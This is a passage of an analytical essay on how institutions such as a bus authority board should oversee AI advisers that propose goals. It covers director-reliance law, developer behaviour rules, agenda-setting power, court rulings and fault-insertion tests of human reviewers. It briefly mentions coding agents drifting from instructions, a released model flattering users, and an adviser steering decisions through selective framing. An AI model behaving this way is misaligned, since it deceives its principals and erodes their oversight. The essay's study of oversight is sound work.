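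Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes these experts as persons, so it's unclear whether a director who relied directly on a chatbot would have the same protection. The director would be much safer if a planner checked the chatbot's work and signed the report. The law therefore gives boards a practical reason to have a human expert review an AI system's work before they vote.

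### Whether an adviser may propose a strategic goal

Chin and colleagues would restrict AI further than the law does. They distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to pursue them, and accept that the two can overlap. Software that tells drivers when to wait at a stop is part of a bus authority's system, but it becomes part of the entity if it also decides whether outlying districts matter.

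They arrange goals in a hierarchy, with lower-level goals serving higher ones. They would let AI set operational goals, such as the gap between buses on one route this afternoon, as long as people check them. For strategic goals, such as the split between districts, they think AI should supply analysis and people should propose the goals. Simon and Siebert, by contrast, have the AI draft its own list of objectives, which people merge with theirs.

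The case for the stricter rule begins with the ability to change goals. Chin and colleagues hold that an entity must be able to set and reset its goals, and that it can lose control even if no machine gains any. A group might become unable to agree on a goal, keep pursuing goals it can't reach, or give up after its first failure. A board that has let software propose its goals for ten years might find that no member can draft one. If members have to write every strategic goal themselves, they keep that skill.

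Operational goals can add up to a strategic one. Suppose the software lengthens the gap between buses in an outlying district by one minute every month. A person checks each change and finds it reasonable, but after ten months a bus that came every 20 minutes comes every 30, and the board has never voted on it. People would have to check the total change as well as each step, and send the question to the board when the total passes a limit.

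The other difficulty is that an AI system can propose a goal through its analysis without stating it. If it reports that 4,000 people finish work after the last bus, and that a night service would cost less than the authority spends on advertising, every member will understand that it is recommending the service. The system chose to look at night workers and to compare the cost with advertising, which makes the service look cheap. An open proposal such as "get night-shift workers home safely" is easier to challenge, because a member can ask why it belongs on the list of goals.

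Banning AI advisers from proposing objectives would also remove a useful check, since people working alone miss many of their own objectives. Simon and Siebert's order, in which people write their own list first, protects members' independence while still letting the AI suggest what they missed. A ban makes more sense where members won't write their own list, because the AI's list would then be the only one.

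### What developers tell their models about goals

An AI adviser's behaviour also depends on rules set by its developer. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, allows a model to pursue only the goals that follow from its instructions. The model may not adopt other goals, such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or earning revenue for OpenAI. It also may not steer users towards its own agenda, even by selectively stressing or omitting facts.

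Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to have good values of its own, but for now to give higher priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part, but may not resist by deception or sabotage. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. When Claude helps train other models, it should follow the intentions of the people it works for and not its own views about what the training should aim at, which comes close to a rule against setting goals.

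Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it could succeed only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

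OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both let a model suggest objectives when asked, so they are closer to Simon and Siebert's position than to that of Chin and colleagues. The two sets of rules differ more over what should happen when an institution's goal is bad. A model with values of its own has a reason to object if a board decides to abandon its poorest district. The same values could also lead it to depart from a goal the board was entitled to choose, as happened with the coding agents that drifted from their instructions. A model without aims of its own should drift less, but it offers less protection against a bad instruction.

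The larger gap for institutions is that these rules rank instructions by their source in the software, not by who holds authority under the institution's mandate. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give the business that builds an application more authority than the person who types into it. If a vendor builds the bus authority's adviser on one of these models, the vendor's instructions generally outrank the board members', even though the city council gave its mandate to the board and not the vendor. Both companies forbid the business to use the model to deceive or manipulate users, but a vendor could still legitimately tell it to discuss only punctuality. The board can correct this by writing the standing instructions itself, or by requiring the vendor to show them to the board and get its approval for every change.

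A login also doesn't show whether a request comes from an office with the power to make it. If the head of planning asks the model to rewrite the authority's priorities, the model may help because the request looks like ordinary work. The authority has to build its own division of powers into the software, for example by letting planners move stops but locking the split between districts until the board's secretary records a vote.

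A model may not follow the rules its developer writes. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally released a model that flattered users, and noticed the problem too late. A board should therefore treat a developer's rules as a description of the developer's aims, and test the adviser on the board's own questions.

### When approval is hollow

Almost everyone in this debate would leave the final vote with people. Critics reply that the vote means little if the adviser has framed every option. This can happen even when board members read every page and vote as they wish.

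The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in 1978, with a model of school budgets that voters could only accept or reject. Suppose 30 percent of the bus authority's service now goes to coverage, and the median member of the board thinks 50 percent would be best. Call the proposed share *x*, and suppose members dislike a share more the further it is from their ideal. The median member prefers the proposal to the present network whenever

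$$|x - 50| < |30 - 50|$$

Any share between 30 and 70 percent would beat the present 30 percent in a vote. An adviser that favours coverage can therefore propose 69 percent and win, although most members would rather have 50. In general, if the median member's ideal is *m* and the present share *q* is below it, the adviser can get almost 2*m* − *q*. If the present share were only 10 percent, it could get nearly 90. An adviser that controls the only proposal therefore has the most power when an institution is far from where its members want it to be, which is also when the institution is most likely to ask for advice.

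In the model, the remedy is the right to amend. If any member may propose another share, somebody will propose 50 percent, which beats 69 and every other alternative. In practice, the right may go unused because members must also be able to work out an alternative, and few could redraw a timetable overnight. For its lung policy, the American transplant network used a tool that let its committee explore other weights and see the predicted results. The bus board could require any adviser to include a similar tool, so that a member can enter 50 percent and get a complete bus network a few minutes later.

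Courts have disagreed about how much real control a decision-maker must have for its approval to count. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company forecasts how much money the fund needs, and its forecasts take effect unless the Federal Communications Commission acts within 14 days. The challengers called this a rubber stamp. The court upheld the arrangement because the company only advised and the commission kept the power to decide.

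The European Union's highest court took a different view in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. European law restricts decisions about people that are made by machines alone. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while banks decided on the loans. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on that score. The ruling covers only decisions about individuals, but its reasoning also fits an institution's choice of goals. If a bus board adopts whatever its adviser proposes, the American court's reasoning implies that the board keeps its authority, while the European court's implies that the board has largely given it up. The European reasoning is the better guide to premise (c), which is about whether people really keep their authority.

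Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can also do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe. Green argues that agencies should first justify using an algorithm, and should show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

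Human advisers also frame options. Civil servants may give a minister three choices, two of them plainly absurd. But she can usually ask another department, and the treasury will readily criticize the transport ministry's plan. If both departments use the same AI system, or systems with similar leanings, she may hear the same framing twice and mistake it for independent agreement. The authority could preserve some rivalry by having a planner draft at least one option without the system and inviting the districts that would lose service to submit another.

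It could also make accepting a recommendation as demanding as rejecting one. If members must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, they should also have to explain why they accept one. A member who can't give a reason without copying it from the adviser's report hasn't yet made the judgement that, under premise 2, is hers to make.

Counting how often the board rejects or changes a proposal is less informative, because a board that accepts everything might have an excellent adviser or might not be checking the proposals properly. A direct test would distinguish the two cases. Airports test their security staff by adding images of weapons to the scans of harmless bags. Similarly, if the board agreed in advance, its secretary could occasionally submit a plan with a serious fault, such as leaving a district with no buses, and withdraw it after the vote. If each of the seven members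 independently had a 20 percent chance of spotting the fault, the board would catch it with probability 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, the probability would be about 30 percent. One test is therefore weak evidence, but a board that missed the fault in four tests out of five would have good reason to doubt that it was still choosing the authority's goals.
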